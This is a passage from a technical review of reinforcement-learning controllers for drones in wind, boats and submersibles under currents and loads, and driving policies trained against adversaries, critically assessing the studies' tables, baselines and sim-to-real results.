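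For each level, Huang trained five policies with PPO and flew each of them ten times at every level. The simulated drone was an 830-gram racer that can push with 4.2 times its weight, and its task was to hover 1 m above the ground. The policies set the motor speeds directly. A flight counted as a crash if the drone hit the ground, tilted by more than 60 degrees or left the test area. The table gives crashes per 50 flights, with a mean wind of 8 m/s in the windy tests:

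| Trained on | Still air | Gusts | Turbulence | Vortices | Flow simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Gusts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turbulence | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Vortices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow simulation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric controller (no training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The crash counts do not support Huang's conclusion that the gust-trained policies rank first among the learned ones in every column. Gust-trained policies lead only in still air. Vortex-trained policies tie with them in gusts and have one fewer crash per 50 flights in each of the other three columns. Position error shows no clear winner either, since the learned policies all average between 0.29 and 0.33 m.

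A difference of one flight is too small to show which kind of wind was best for training. The results do support the weaker claim that gusts that took little compute prepared this drone about as well as vortices or a flow simulation that took about 20 hours to run. Oddly, policies trained on turbulence crashed 22 times in 250 flights, while policies trained without wind crashed 18 times. One poor network could account for this, because each of the five networks flew 50 of the 250 flights.

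Several of the policies also crashed in still air, so the table's results partly reflect poor flying unrelated to wind. An 8 m/s wind accelerates this racing drone by only about 0.5 m/s², a twentieth of gravity, so the drone has to lean only about 3 degrees into the wind to hold its position. None of the learned policies reached the thrust limit, even in a 12 m/s wind.

Huang repeated the study with a simulated 27-gram drone. Its drag is similar to the racer's but its mass is 30 times smaller, so the same wind accelerates it at about 8 m/s². It has to lean about 39 degrees, which leaves much less room before the 60-degree limit. In turbulence at 8 m/s, policies trained without wind crashed least, at 36 per cent, and those trained on vortices, which had crashed least on the racer, crashed most, at 58 per cent. Huang states that gust training came first on this drone as well, but it did not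 have the lowest crash rate in this test.

The simulator also omits some of the realism that the study was meant to test, because it applies the wind as a single force at the drone's centre of mass. A vortex can therefore push the drone but cannot twist it by blowing harder on one rotor than on another. Calculating the wind at each rotor might reveal a larger difference between controllers trained in different winds.

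On the racer, the geometric controller held position better in wind than every learned policy. Its average error was 0.14 to 0.16 m, about half of theirs, and it never crashed. Huang had tuned it once, on the same drone in still air. On the 27-gram drone, it beat most of the learned policies in strong wind, but every controller failed at 12 m/s, when the wind exceeded the drone's top speed. A PID controller crashed in every windy test on the racer, but it used settings from the 27-gram drone, so this is little evidence against well-tuned PID. Huang recommends geometric control when a good model of the drone is available, and thinks learning is worthwhile mainly when there isn't one.

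### Estimating the disturbance in flight

A policy trained by randomisation alone has to find one way of flying that suits every drone and wind in its training range, which can make it less accurate. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* describes one such policy, trained for a 31.5-gram drone with random forces of up to 0.1 N along each axis, about a third of the drone's weight. On the real drone with no payload, it hovered with an average error of 11.1 cm and oscillated so badly that the researchers did not risk adding a payload. A policy trained without disturbances had an error of 7.4 cm, and one that estimated the disturbance during flight had an error of 2.4 cm.

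A drone can estimate a disturbance without a wind sensor, because its motion shows what gravity and thrust cannot explain:

disturbance = a − g − T/m

In this formula, a is the drone's acceleration, g the acceleration due to gravity, T the thrust and m the mass. All except the mass have a direction. If a level drone accelerates east at 2 m/s² while its thrust exactly balances gravity, the disturbance is 2 m/s² to the east. Sensor noise and errors in the thrust model make the direct calculation unreliable, so Tang and colleagues trained a network to estimate the disturbance from the last ten readings, which span a third of a second.

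In teacher-student training, a teacher policy first learns to fly with the true disturbance as an extra input, which is available only in simulation. A student network then learns to estimate that disturbance from recent motion, which a real drone can measure. In the 31.5-gram drone study, the teacher received the disturbance as three forces and three turning moments. The researchers recorded the teacher over about 60,000 simulated flights and trained the student to predict these six values from the last 64 readings of the drone's motion, commands and motor signals. On the real drone, the student's predictions replace the true values.

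The student's predictions were consistently offset on the hardware, and the researchers corrected them with data from three short flights. They then added up to 25 per cent of the drone's weight at its centre. With the student's estimates, the average error stayed between 2.4 and 3.0 cm, while the average error of the policy trained without disturbances rose from 7.4 to 16.0 cm. In three of the four tests, the student's estimates gave better results than the calculated true disturbance. The researchers suggest that the calculation missed small errors in the payload's weight and position.

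These tests used payloads but did not include wind. The estimates also depend on the motors behaving as they did in simulation. As motors wear unevenly, the same signal no longer produces the same thrust, so the researchers expect the estimates to get worse.

Al Tasim and Sun (2026), in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, estimate the wind's speed and direction instead of its force. They worked entirely in simulation, with a 2.59-kilogram drone in turbulence. Their network's estimate, averaged over a level flight, is within about 0.4 m/s of the mean horizontal wind. A PPO policy uses the estimate to add a correction to a PD controller, which is PID without the sum of past errors. Across mean winds of 4 to 12 m/s, the correction cut the average horizontal error by 48 per cent, from 1.32 m to 0.68 m.

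To measure how much the wind estimate helped, Al Tasim and Sun ran the same policy with its wind inputs set to zero. The error was then 0.99 m, so they attribute nearly half of the improvement to the estimate. That share may be too high, because the policy had learned that zero means still air, so the test gave it false information about the wind. A policy trained without wind inputs might have done better.

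The PD controller is also a weak baseline, because in a steady wind it settles away from its target, at the point where its correction balances the wind. A PID controller, which also uses the sum of past errors, would remove much of that offset.

The estimate made horizontal tracking slightly worse in the lightest wind of the climbing flights, 3 m/s, because its noise had more effect than the wind. In level flight at 13 to 15 m/s, above the training range, the learned correction kept the error on the worst flight to 3.8 m, compared with 47 m for the PD controller alone. The simulator capped the mean wind at 20 m/s, so the test left out some of the strongest conditions.

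### Choosing a route that suits the wind

Tang and colleagues subtract their estimate of the disturbance from the acceleration command, so that the drone pushes back against the wind. They also give the estimate to the policy, which can then choose a safer route. The reward penalises the drone for leaving too little space on the side the wind pushes it towards. The required space is 0.5 m plus 0.3 m for every m/s² of disturbance, so at 4 m/s² the drone should keep 1.7 m clear.

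One test of wind-aware route choice used a simulated obstacle course with a 7.5 m/s crosswind. A drone that only pushed back against the wind succeeded in 12 of 20 flights with the wind from one side and in none of 20 with it from the other. With the wind-aware policy, the drone succeeded in all 40 flights and passed the central obstacles on the opposite side when the wind reversed. The average benefit was much smaller, at 8.3 percentage points over 12 combinations of wind type and strength, with 50 random trials each.

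In real flights, fans blew air at up to about 7.2 m/s through two indoor obstacle courses. The wind-aware drone completed 18 of 20 flights, the version that only pushed back against the wind completed 13, and two earlier navigation systems completed 11 and 10. If the wind-aware version were no better than the one that only pushed back, a lead at least this large would still occur about one time in 16. The policy worked on the real drone without further training, but the wind estimator needed about ten minutes of data from piloted flights recorded with motion capture.

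### Leaving gusts to a classical controller

The learned policy that Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *GustPilot*, designed for a 50-gram drone does not receive any wind estimate. It requests a velocity that will take the drone through the next gate, and a classical controller deals with the gusts. The controller uses incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), which corrects the previous thrust by the error in acceleration:

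new thrust = previous thrust + (desired acceleration − measured acceleration)

Thrust here is divided by mass so that all the terms have the same units. If a gust adds 2 m/s² of acceleration to the east, the accelerometer measures it, and the controller adds 2 m/s² of thrust to the west. The controller needs clean acceleration readings but no model of the wind, and the filters that remove sensor noise also delay its response.

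Habel and colleagues trained the policy with one gate and one fan, then flew it indoors through up to six gates with up to four fans. For comparison, they flew the same design with the drone's default PID controller in place of INDI. Each version flew ten times in each of four scenarios. The score averages the share of flights completed, the share of gates passed and a measure of how rarely the drone touched a gate. It is zero if no flight finished.

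| Scenario | Score with INDI | Score with default PID |
|---|---|---|
| No wind | 98.8% | 88.9% |
| Four fixed fans | 97.2% | 0% |
| One fan following the drone | 92.5% | 58.3% |
| One fan following the drone, one moving gate | 90.0% | 0% |

The two versions shared the same policy design and training procedure, so most of the difference between them comes from the classical controller. The size of that difference depends on how well the PID controller suited the task. In the last scenario, the team had to cut the requested speeds by 35 per cent to get a PID run good enough to plot, so the PID controller was struggling to follow the policy's commands as well as to resist the wind.

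Neither removing nor keeping the inner controller is best for every drone. MonoRace removed it to gain speed and raced a powerful drone in still air at up to 28 m/s. GustPilot, which flew a light drone through fan jets at about 1.3 m/s, kept it to resist gusts.

### Simulation, fans and the open air

| Study | Drone | Disturbance | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | 830 g and 27 g | Wind up to 12 m/s | Simulation |
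| Al Tasim and Sun | 2.59 kg | Mean wind up to 15 m/s | Simulation |
| Tang and colleagues | Small drone with a laser scanner | Fans, up to about 7.2 m/s | Simulation and indoor flights |
| Habel and colleagues | 50 g | Fans, up to 3.5 m/s during flights | Indoor flights |
| *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* | 31.5 g | Payloads, no wind | Real flights |

None of these studies reports flights outdoors in natural wind. A fan is a limited substitute because its jet is narrow and weakens with distance. A drone can fly out of the jet, whereas a natural gust can surround the drone and push it for several seconds. Tang and colleagues trained with wind that had the same speed everywhere at any moment, and they left systematic testing in wind that varies from place to place for future work.

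Outdoors, the drone also has to work out its own position while the wind pushes it. Habel and colleagues used motion capture to supply their drone's position throughout its flights, which removed the kind of error that brought down M17. Tang and colleagues' drone found its own position with its laser scanner, so its flights are better evidence for outdoor use in that respect.

Huang considers it defensible to fly a gust-trained policy zero-shot for the first time on a powerful racing drone, provided the team starts with hovering under motion capture, then tests in wind from fans, and only then flies outdoors. For a drone as light as 27 grams, Huang advises against relying on a fixed policy. The alternative is a geometric controller that uses a running estimate of the disturbance, with a learned policy above it that decides where to fly.

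## Training and field-testing underwater and surface vehicles

Currents disturb boats and submersibles much as wind disturbs drones, but water is about 800 times as dense as air, so a current pushes much harder than a wind of the same speed. The surrounding water also changes how a vehicle responds to its thrusters, which often react slowly. Satellite navigation does not work below the surface.

### The forces on a vehicle in water

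The usual starting point for a simulator is an equation of motion from the textbooks of the marine engineer Thor Fossen:

Mν̇ + C(ν)ν + D(ν)ν + g(η) = τ_thrusters + τ_disturbance

Here ν holds six velocities (forward, sideways, vertical, roll, pitch and yaw), ν̇ is their rate of change, and η holds the position and orientation.

| Term | What it represents | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mν̇ | Accelerating the vehicle and the water around it | The water's share, called added mass |
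| C(ν)ν | Forces and moments that link one direction of movement to another | Errors in M carry over to it |
| D(ν)ν | Damping, the water's drag on movement and rotation | Most of it, especially for turning |
| g(η) | Weight and buoyancy | Where each force acts after a change of payload |
| τ_thrusters | Forces and moments from the thrusters | Delay, wear and battery state |
| τ_disturbance | Wind, waves, currents, a towed net | Strength, direction and timing |

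*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) gives values for the BlueROV2 Heavy, a small submersible with eight thrusters. Its mass is 11.5 kg, but moving it up or down also moves the surrounding water, which adds the equivalent of 14.6 kg. The thrusters therefore have to accelerate an effective mass of about 26 kg vertically and 17 kg forwards. Forward drag rises from 6.6 N at 0.5 m/s to 22 N at 1 m/s, so the vehicle needs more than three times the thrust to stay in place when a head-on current doubles between those speeds.

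Buoyancy can tilt a vehicle when it acts at a different point from the weight. The BlueROV2's buoyancy is about 115 N, so if it acts just 1 cm ahead of the centre of mass, it applies a nose-up moment of about 1.1 N·m for the whole dive. A new camera housing can cause such a shift.

Simulators often simplify the equation. Some replace the current with a random force that doesn't change with the vehicle's speed, although real drag depends on speed relative to the water. Others leave out the C term at low speeds. In Chin and colleagues' simulated pipeline inspection, including the C term cut one learned controller's distance error by about 19 per cent.

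### A boat that collects floating waste

In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025) tested whether a policy could keep a boat on course when its load changed. The boat, a Kingfisher, is a 36 kg catamaran, 1.35 m long, with one thruster on each hull. Its task was to drive over floating waste and catch it in a net, passing within 30 cm of the target. A filling net makes the boat heavier, slows it and can pull it to one side.

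The policy received the boat's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and the distance and direction of the target. It set the two thruster commands directly. Training with PPO took about ten minutes on one graphics card, with these random variations:

| Simulated quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Drag on turning (the part proportional to turning rate) | ±100% |
| Other damping values | ±10% |
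| Centre of mass | Up to 10 cm from its normal position |
| Outside force and turning moment | ±2.5 N and ±1 N·m |
| Thruster force | Up to 50% |
| Error in measured position and orientation | ±3 cm and ±1.4° |

For the field test, the team fixed a 4 kg weight 38 cm to the right of the boat's centre. They also towed a floating net of partly filled water bottles from a point about 21 cm to the right. They had no wind sensor, so they let the boat drift for eight minutes and recorded its speed. It drifted forwards at up to 0.34 m/s, about a fifth of its top speed.

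The comparison controller was MPC. The energy index in the table is the sum of the sizes of all thruster commands, and the extra distance is measured against a straight line to the target.

| | Learned: normal | Learned: disturbed | Change | MPC: normal | MPC: disturbed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per metre | 1.09 s | 1.25 s | +14% | 1.18 s | 1.35 s | +15% |
| Energy index per metre | 28.6 | 36.2 | +27% | 33.5 | 36.5 | +9% |
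| Extra distance | 0.25 m | 0.16 m | −35% | 0.70 m | 0.78 m | +11% |

With the net attached, the boat slowed by about the same percentage under both controllers. The learned policy still drove it faster and on a straighter path, but had to work the thrusters harder against the sideways pull, and its 14 per cent energy advantage almost disappeared. Its path was straighter with the net than without it because the slower boat had more time to turn towards the target.

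The weight was a milder test than it appears, because it moves the loaded boat's centre of mass by about 4 cm, well inside the 10 cm training range. The net was a better test of unfamiliar conditions, since training varied the forward drag by only 10 per cent, though the random pushes may have prepared the policy for some of the net's pull.

The MPC could also have been stronger. Its model included only drag proportional to speed, but the team's measurements showed that the boat's forward drag was entirely proportional to the square of speed. The MPC also had no running estimate of the disturbance. These limitations weaken the simulated comparison too, in which the team moved the centre of mass by up to 12.5 cm. The learned policy reached nearly all of the 399 targets at each setting, while the MPC's success rate fell sharply.

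### Two seconds to reverse thrust

On the water, the learned policy had trouble reaching nearby targets that lay well to one side. To reach them, the boat had to turn almost on the spot, and it kept turning too far. It made these turns much better in simulation.

The team could not tell from the field recordings whether the simulator had the wrong drag, inertia or thruster response, because all three affect a turn. The sound of the propellers suggested a delay, so the team used an oscilloscope to measure the signal reaching the motor controllers. A microcontroller in the boat was limiting how quickly each command could change, so going from full reverse to full ahead took about two seconds.

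Suppose the boat is turning with one thruster full ahead and the other full astern. To stop the turn, the policy commands both thrusters to reverse. The simulated thrusters reverse at once, but the real ones keep pushing the boat into the turn for about a second. At 30 degrees per second (an invented figure), the bow swings roughly another 30 degrees before the thrusters start to slow it. By then the target may lie on the other side of the bow, and the boat overshoots again in the opposite direction.

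Randomising thruster strength does not reproduce this fault, because a thruster at half strength responds weakly but immediately, whereas the limiter's response depends on the previous command. The policy did not receive its previous command, so it had little information about what the thrusters were doing. The MPC avoided the problem by turning slowly or backing towards the target.

In *Learning to Swim*, Cai, Chang and Girdhar (2024) also left motor delay out of their simulator. To keep their real submersible stable, they had to smooth large jumps between its measured and desired orientation.

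### The same trials in simulation and on the water

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) added the limiter to their simulators and gave the policy its previous commands. They trained the policy in Isaac Lab and tested it in a second simulator, Gazebo, which calculates the physics independently. They then repeated the Gazebo trials on the real Kingfisher.

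Changing light and reflections make it hard to repeat a camera trial exactly, so the team used simulated perception for most trials. The software calculates where a target at a programmed position would appear in the camera image, adds a chosen error, and converts the result back to a position on the water. It works the same way in Gazebo and on the real boat, which steers towards a target that exists only in software.

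The boat made 15 approaches under each of 14 conditions, both in simulation and in the field, for a total of 210 in each setting. An approach succeeded if the boat came within 15 cm of the target on its first pass.

| Condition | Successes in simulation | Successes in the field | Field energy index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 33 |
| Position data 0.1 s late | 15 | 15 | 33 |
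| Limiter missing from training | 14 | 11 | 64 |
| Limiter missing and position data late | 10 | 9 | 64 |
| Right thruster command halved | 15 | 14 | 53 |
| 5.2 kg load, 20 cm off centre | 15 | 15 | 42 |
| Target wrong by up to 50 pixels | 15 | 15 | 34 |
| Right thruster command cut by 30%, off-centre load and 50-pixel error | 15 | 15 | 55 |

The other six conditions were milder, and every approach succeeded. Ten of the 11 misses in the field came from the policy that had trained without the limiter. This policy also used about twice as much energy, because it kept swinging the boat from side to side.

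Gazebo included the limiter, so simulated tests exposed the faulty policy before the boat reached the water, though they produced one miss compared with four in the field trials. In the 2025 study, neither simulator had included the limiter, so the Gazebo tests had given no such warning.

The new policy succeeded after training on narrower ranges than the 2025 policy. Random pushes reached 0.3 N instead of 2.5 N, thruster strength varied by 10 per cent instead of 50, and drag stayed fixed. The studies differ in too many ways to credit the thruster model alone, but the 2026 trials with and without the limiter isolate the limiter's effect.

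Even with 15 successes in 15 approaches, the true failure rate could be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The paired simulated and real trials also did not always use the same conditions. According to the published settings, the heaviest simulated load moved the boat's centre of gravity by 20 cm, but a 5.2 kg load placed 20 cm off centre on the real boat moves it by only about 2.5 cm. Agreement between those trials is therefore weak evidence that the simulator handles loads correctly.

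Finally, the team switched to the real camera and put 40 plastic bottles in the water over five trials. The boat collected 35 without help. The other five drifted out of the search area, and a person steered the boat to them. The trials took place on one day in areas without obstacles, and the policy cannot avoid obstacles.

### Submerged vehicles in tanks

Many earlier learned controllers for submersibles adjusted a classical controller or replaced only part of it. Chaffre, Wheare and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance*, describe a 2019 tank experiment in which a learned policy controlled horizontal position and a classical controller handled depth and orientation. The vehicle completed its task, but somewhat less accurately than in simulation.

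Chaffre and colleagues used SAC to adjust the settings of a PID controller while a BlueROV held position in an indoor tank. Two extra thrusters created currents that the vehicle could not measure, so the policy had to infer their effect from the inertial sensor, much as the drone estimators inferred wind from motion. The team reports three times the performance of the same controller with fixed settings.

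Cai and colleagues gave their policy direct control of all six thrusters on the submersible CUREE. When a person dragged the vehicle aside with a stick in a small tank, it returned to its original position and orientation. The team found that the policy performed comparably to hand-tuned PID controllers.

In a simulation run before the tank test, the vehicle had less buoyancy, acting 20 cm ahead of the centre of mass. Moderate randomisation during training cut the mean squared orientation error from 0.40 to 0.20. Doubling the randomisation range brought no further gain and raised the position error from 0.081 to 0.104, close to the 0.108 of a policy trained without randomisation.

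In *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles*, Tunçay, Andres and Carlucho (2025) trained policies within minutes and ran them on a BlueROV2 Heavy in an indoor tank. They compared PPO with a variant of SAC and with short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which uses the simulator's equations to calculate how each action should change. The vehicle first followed a spiral, then had to hold its position while someone pulled its tether.

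| Controller | Position error on spiral | Position error under pulls | Orientation error under pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 9.9 cm | 8.4 cm | 8.5° |
| PPO | 16.4 cm | 15.0 cm | 10.0° |
| SAC variant | 15.7 cm | 19.2 cm | 9.7° |
| MPC | 31.5 cm | 23.2 cm | 22.2° |

The pulls were done by hand, in different directions and at varying times, so the controllers did not face identical disturbances. The results do not include the number of repeated runs, and the team notes that a better model could improve the MPC.

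When the vehicle had to hold a large pitch angle, a small error remained. The researchers suspect that buoyancy caused it, because their simulator assumed that buoyancy acted exactly at the centre of mass. They randomised only the strength of simulated gravity. This mimicked changes in buoyancy but never produced a tilting moment. The policy also received only current errors and velocities, so it could not correct a constant offset as a PID controller does.

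### When randomisation does not make up for poor drag

Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026), in *CORL-AUV*, studied how much the drag model matters when training also uses randomisation. They trained policies for a 25.9 kg submersible with six thrusters, using three models:

| Drag model | How it works | Average force error |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Treats the vehicle as a box with the same mass and inertia | 18.5 N |
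| Coasting | Fits drag to 89 runs in which the real vehicle coasted towards a stop | 27.2 N |
| Flow | Uses networks trained on computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which solves the equations of water flow | 8.3 N |

The errors are measured against a more complete CFD calculation, not against measurements in water, and this comparison favours the flow model. The coasting runs were also mostly slow, so that model does worse at higher speeds.

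One computational fluid dynamics simulation takes about 100 seconds, too long to repeat at every training step. The team ran about 273,000 simulations in advance, treating straight-line movement and rotation separately, and trained two networks to reproduce the results. The networks are about 700,000 times faster than the simulations, but they miss some of the interaction between movement and rotation.

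The researchers then fixed a 0.907 kg weight to the submersible's stern. They had trained a policy with each drag model while varying the vehicle's volume and center of buoyancy over ranges that should have covered this load. In a tank, the submersible had to reach three waypoints on a square course, each in the correct position and orientation. In five runs, the flow-trained policy reached all 15 waypoints, and the other two policies reached none. The coasting-trained policy had earned almost its usual reward in simulation, which wrongly suggested that it would succeed in the tank.

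Roche and colleagues conclude that randomisation may not compensate for errors in the basic model. Their experiment supports this for the quantities they randomised, but they did not randomise drag. A policy trained on a wide range of drag values might have coped better with the same load. They also tested only one policy per drag model with the load attached, so luck in training may explain part of the difference.

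For tests at sea, the team trained a separate policy with each drag model, varying the volume and the position of the buoyancy half as much as for the load test. They ran these three policies, without the load, in a fairly calm part of Lameshur Bay in the US Virgin Islands. Each policy made five runs along three 4 m lines, two of which were almost parallel to a slight current. Compared with the box-trained policy, the flow-trained one had a 19 per cent lower median tracking error, took 11 per cent less time and used 31 per cent less control effort. The comparison did not include a classical controller.

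### Losing sight of the target

In *AquaOrbit*, Yao, Leng and colleagues (2026) randomised drag, scaling both damping and added mass by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and modelled thruster delay. Their 16 kg robot had to circle a printed marker while keeping it in camera view.

Particles, obstacles or the robot's own movement can hide the marker. When that happens, the software stores the robot's depth and roll, and the heading and pitch that point towards the marker's last position. The policy learned to return to these values and hold them until the marker reappeared. In training, the simulator hid the marker for up to 280 time steps, or about 2.8 seconds.

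The real tests took place in an indoor pond 5 m long, 3 m wide and 1.8 m deep. The robot completed 29 of 35 runs:

| Task | Completed runs |
|---|---|
| Ellipse | 7 of 8 |
| Figure of eight | 9 of 11 |
| Three-dimensional orbit with the camera blocked at times | 5 of 6 |
| Three-dimensional orbit around a moving marker | 8 of 10 |

On one run, someone blocked the camera for eight seconds, nearly three times as long as in training, and the robot's pitch and roll stayed within 2 degrees. Holding still is easier than continuing the orbit, though, and the policy does not predict where a moving target will go. Failures on the ellipse and figure of eight occurred near the pond floor, where contact with the bottom suddenly pitched the robot and made it lose the marker. The positions came from the robot's own sensors, with no independent check.

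The team compared the policy with PID only in Gazebo. With a moving target and random interruptions to the camera signal, the results over 20 trials were:

| Controller | With recovery behaviour | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 20 completed | 9 completed |
| PID | 18 completed | 5 completed |

The recovery behaviour made a much larger difference than the choice between learning and PID. The learned policy kept the marker better centred than PID with recovery, with an average error of 5.2 degrees against 9.6, but the two followed the path about equally well.

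### From tanks to long missions

| Study | Where the hardware ran | Main disturbance | Number of tests | Classical controller on the same hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and colleagues, 2025 | Outdoors, on the surface | Wind, off-centre load, towed net | Averages only | MPC |
| Batista and colleagues, 2026 | Outdoors, on the surface | Wind, load, weak thruster, false target positions | 210 approaches and 40 bottles | None |
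| Chaffre and colleagues | Indoor tank | Currents from thrusters | More than 180,000 time steps | Fixed settings |
| Cai and colleagues | Small tank | Pushes with a stick | Not counted here | Hand-tuned PID |
| Tunçay and colleagues | Indoor tank | Pulls on the tether | Not stated | MPC |
| Roche and colleagues | Tank and calm bay | Extra load in the tank, slight current in the bay | 5 runs per policy in each of these tests | None |
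| Yao and colleagues | Indoor pond | Blocked camera, moving target | 35 runs | None |

Only one of the five teams working with submerged vehicles reports measurements from open water. Its 15 runs in a bay covered about 180 m of measured track in total. The surface trials are stronger evidence for outdoor use, but boats can use satellite navigation, which submerged vehicles cannot. The system on the Kingfisher boat was accurate to 2 cm.

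The open-water tests of submersibles included no classical controllers, which matters because simulation suggests that these are hard to beat. Chin and colleagues compared five learning algorithms with six classical and model-based controllers on simulated pipeline inspection. PPO and feedback linearisation, which uses a model to cancel the water's forces, completed every run and were among the most accurate. PID also completed every run, but with larger errors. Feedback linearisation had an advantage because its model matched the simulator, whereas no engineer has a model that matches a real vehicle.

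Some errors too small to notice in short tests build up over long missions. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a submersible's position estimate drifts when it has to add up its own movements, with only occasional corrections from sound signals. An error of 1 cm/s in measured speed becomes a position error of 36 m after an hour and 288 m after eight. The policy may then follow its instructions accurately and still take the vehicle to the wrong place. Tunçay and colleagues avoided this drift with motion capture, while Cai and colleagues and Roche and colleagues used printed markers at known positions.

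Energy use also matters more on a long mission. Xu and colleagues point out that strong corrections may keep a vehicle stable in the short term but drain its battery. If the Kingfisher's battery use rose in proportion to its energy index, the 27 per cent increase with the net and weight would shorten its range by about a fifth.

Underwater sound links are slow and unreliable, so an operator may be unable to take over as someone did for five of the 40 bottles. Xu and colleagues therefore call for tests of rare large errors and of how often a vehicle exceeds its limits over a long mission. If a fault occurs on average once every ten hours, an hour of tank tests has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, while an eight-hour dive has a 55 per cent chance of encountering it.

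## Training driving policies against an adversary

Cars have to cope with other drivers, and perhaps with someone who feeds them false sensor readings, as well as the physical conditions that are the main challenge for drones and submersibles. A crash often requires a rare combination of circumstances, and a simulator that chooses conditions at random may almost never produce it. Adversarial training therefore adds a second learner that searches for such combinations while the driving policy is learning.

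### The training loop

The second learner, the adversary, can alter the driver's observations or control other cars in the simulation. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Keep the driving policy fixed and train the adversary to make it fail.
2. Keep the adversary fixed and train the driving policy to withstand it.
3. Go back to step 1, because the improved policy now fails in different situations.

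Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced this approach in 2017 as robust adversarial reinforcement learning. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) gives the objective for driving as

max over π, min over ψ in Ψ, of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the driving policy, ψ is the adversary, and Ψ is the set of adversaries whose behaviour is physically plausible. This is the worst-case objective with a learned opponent in place of the least favourable simulator. In this zero-sum game, the adversary gains exactly what the driver loses. Ideally, training ends when neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In practice, training is often unstable, and the adversary may converge to a single unrealistic attack.

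### Penalising unstable outputs

Many methods also penalise the driver when a small change in its observation causes a large change in its output. He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, measure the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the policy's action probabilities for the true observation, Q its probabilities for the false one, and M the average of P and Q. Then

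JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(a) × log₂[P(a)/M(a)] over all actions a. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The adversary looks for the permitted observation error that makes the divergence largest, and the driver learns to keep it small while still earning reward.

A small divergence can still change what the vehicle does. He and colleagues give these figures for a policy trained with D3QN, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action and takes the best one. They converted its estimates into percentages:

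| Observation | Turn right | Turn left | Keep going | Accelerate | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 13 | 20 | 21 | 34 | 13 |
| False | 38 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 13 |

The divergence between the two rows is only about 0.08, but that is enough to change the preferred action from accelerating to turning right, because no action was clearly preferred to begin with.

He and colleagues trained their own policy in simulated motorway traffic, and it had no collisions in any test, with or without attacks. A safety mask also blocked dangerous actions during training and testing, so the result cannot be attributed to adversarial training alone. An earlier method, which trained against false observations but had no mask, helps to separate the two effects. In normal traffic, an attack raised that method's number of collisions by 6 per cent, while PPO's rose almost sevenfold. Adversarial training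 probably explains much of the resistance to attack, and the mask probably prevented the remaining collisions.

The team also ran the policies on a small, low-speed vehicle in an empty laboratory space 8 m square. The vehicle had to drive straight for 150 steps, about five seconds, with the attack starting halfway. All five copies of the new policy drove straight, while four of the five PPO copies and all five SAC copies turned. The new policy put nearly 100 per cent of its probability on accelerating, both before and during the attack, but a policy that ignored its sensors and always accelerated would also have passed this test, because the room was empty.

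### Should the adversary aim only for crashes?

Recent driving studies often abandon the zero-sum game, because the driver's reward covers more than safety. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, use this reward at each step:

r = v/15 − c

The car's speed v is in metres per second, and c is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts up to 30 steps. Without discounting, a car that drives at 12 m/s and crashes on the 15th step earns 15 × 0.8 − 1 = 11, while a car that stands still throughout earns 0. A zero-sum adversary would therefore do better by keeping the car at a standstill than by causing that crash.

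A crash penalty above 12 would reverse the ranking in this example, but it could also make the driver more timid. Fan and colleagues instead leave the driver's reward unchanged and give the adversary its own reward, 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The result is a general-sum game, in which one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* argues for keeping the zero-sum game. An adversary that earns reward only for collisions has no reason to force a car off the road, so the driver may learn to avoid certain collisions and remain vulnerable to everything else. Such an adversary may also be too aggressive for the driver to learn from. The paper's method, ADV-0, gives the adversary the exact negative of the driver's return but keeps its behavior close to recorded traffic.

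In ADV-0, a network proposes several paths for another car, and the software estimates the driver's return J for each. It picks a path with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), where τ controls how strongly it favours harmful paths. For example, if three paths have returns of 10, 6 and 2 and τ is 4, the most harmful path comes up about two-thirds of the time. With a much smaller τ, it would come up almost every time, while a larger τ would give the driver more variety. The software also trains the network on pairs of these paths, treating the more harmful one as the better answer, so the proposed paths change as the driver improves.

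Whether an adversary should look only for collisions depends partly on what the policy controls. The policy in Fan and colleagues' study sets only the car's acceleration, so it cannot steer off the road, and an adversary that looks only for collisions misses little. If the policy also steers, such an adversary could miss cases where the car leaves the road.

### How CARRL works

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (January 2026), Wei, Fan and colleagues presented criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL). They argue that danger in driving is concentrated in a few moments, so an adversary that interferes at every step gives the driver a distorted picture of the road.

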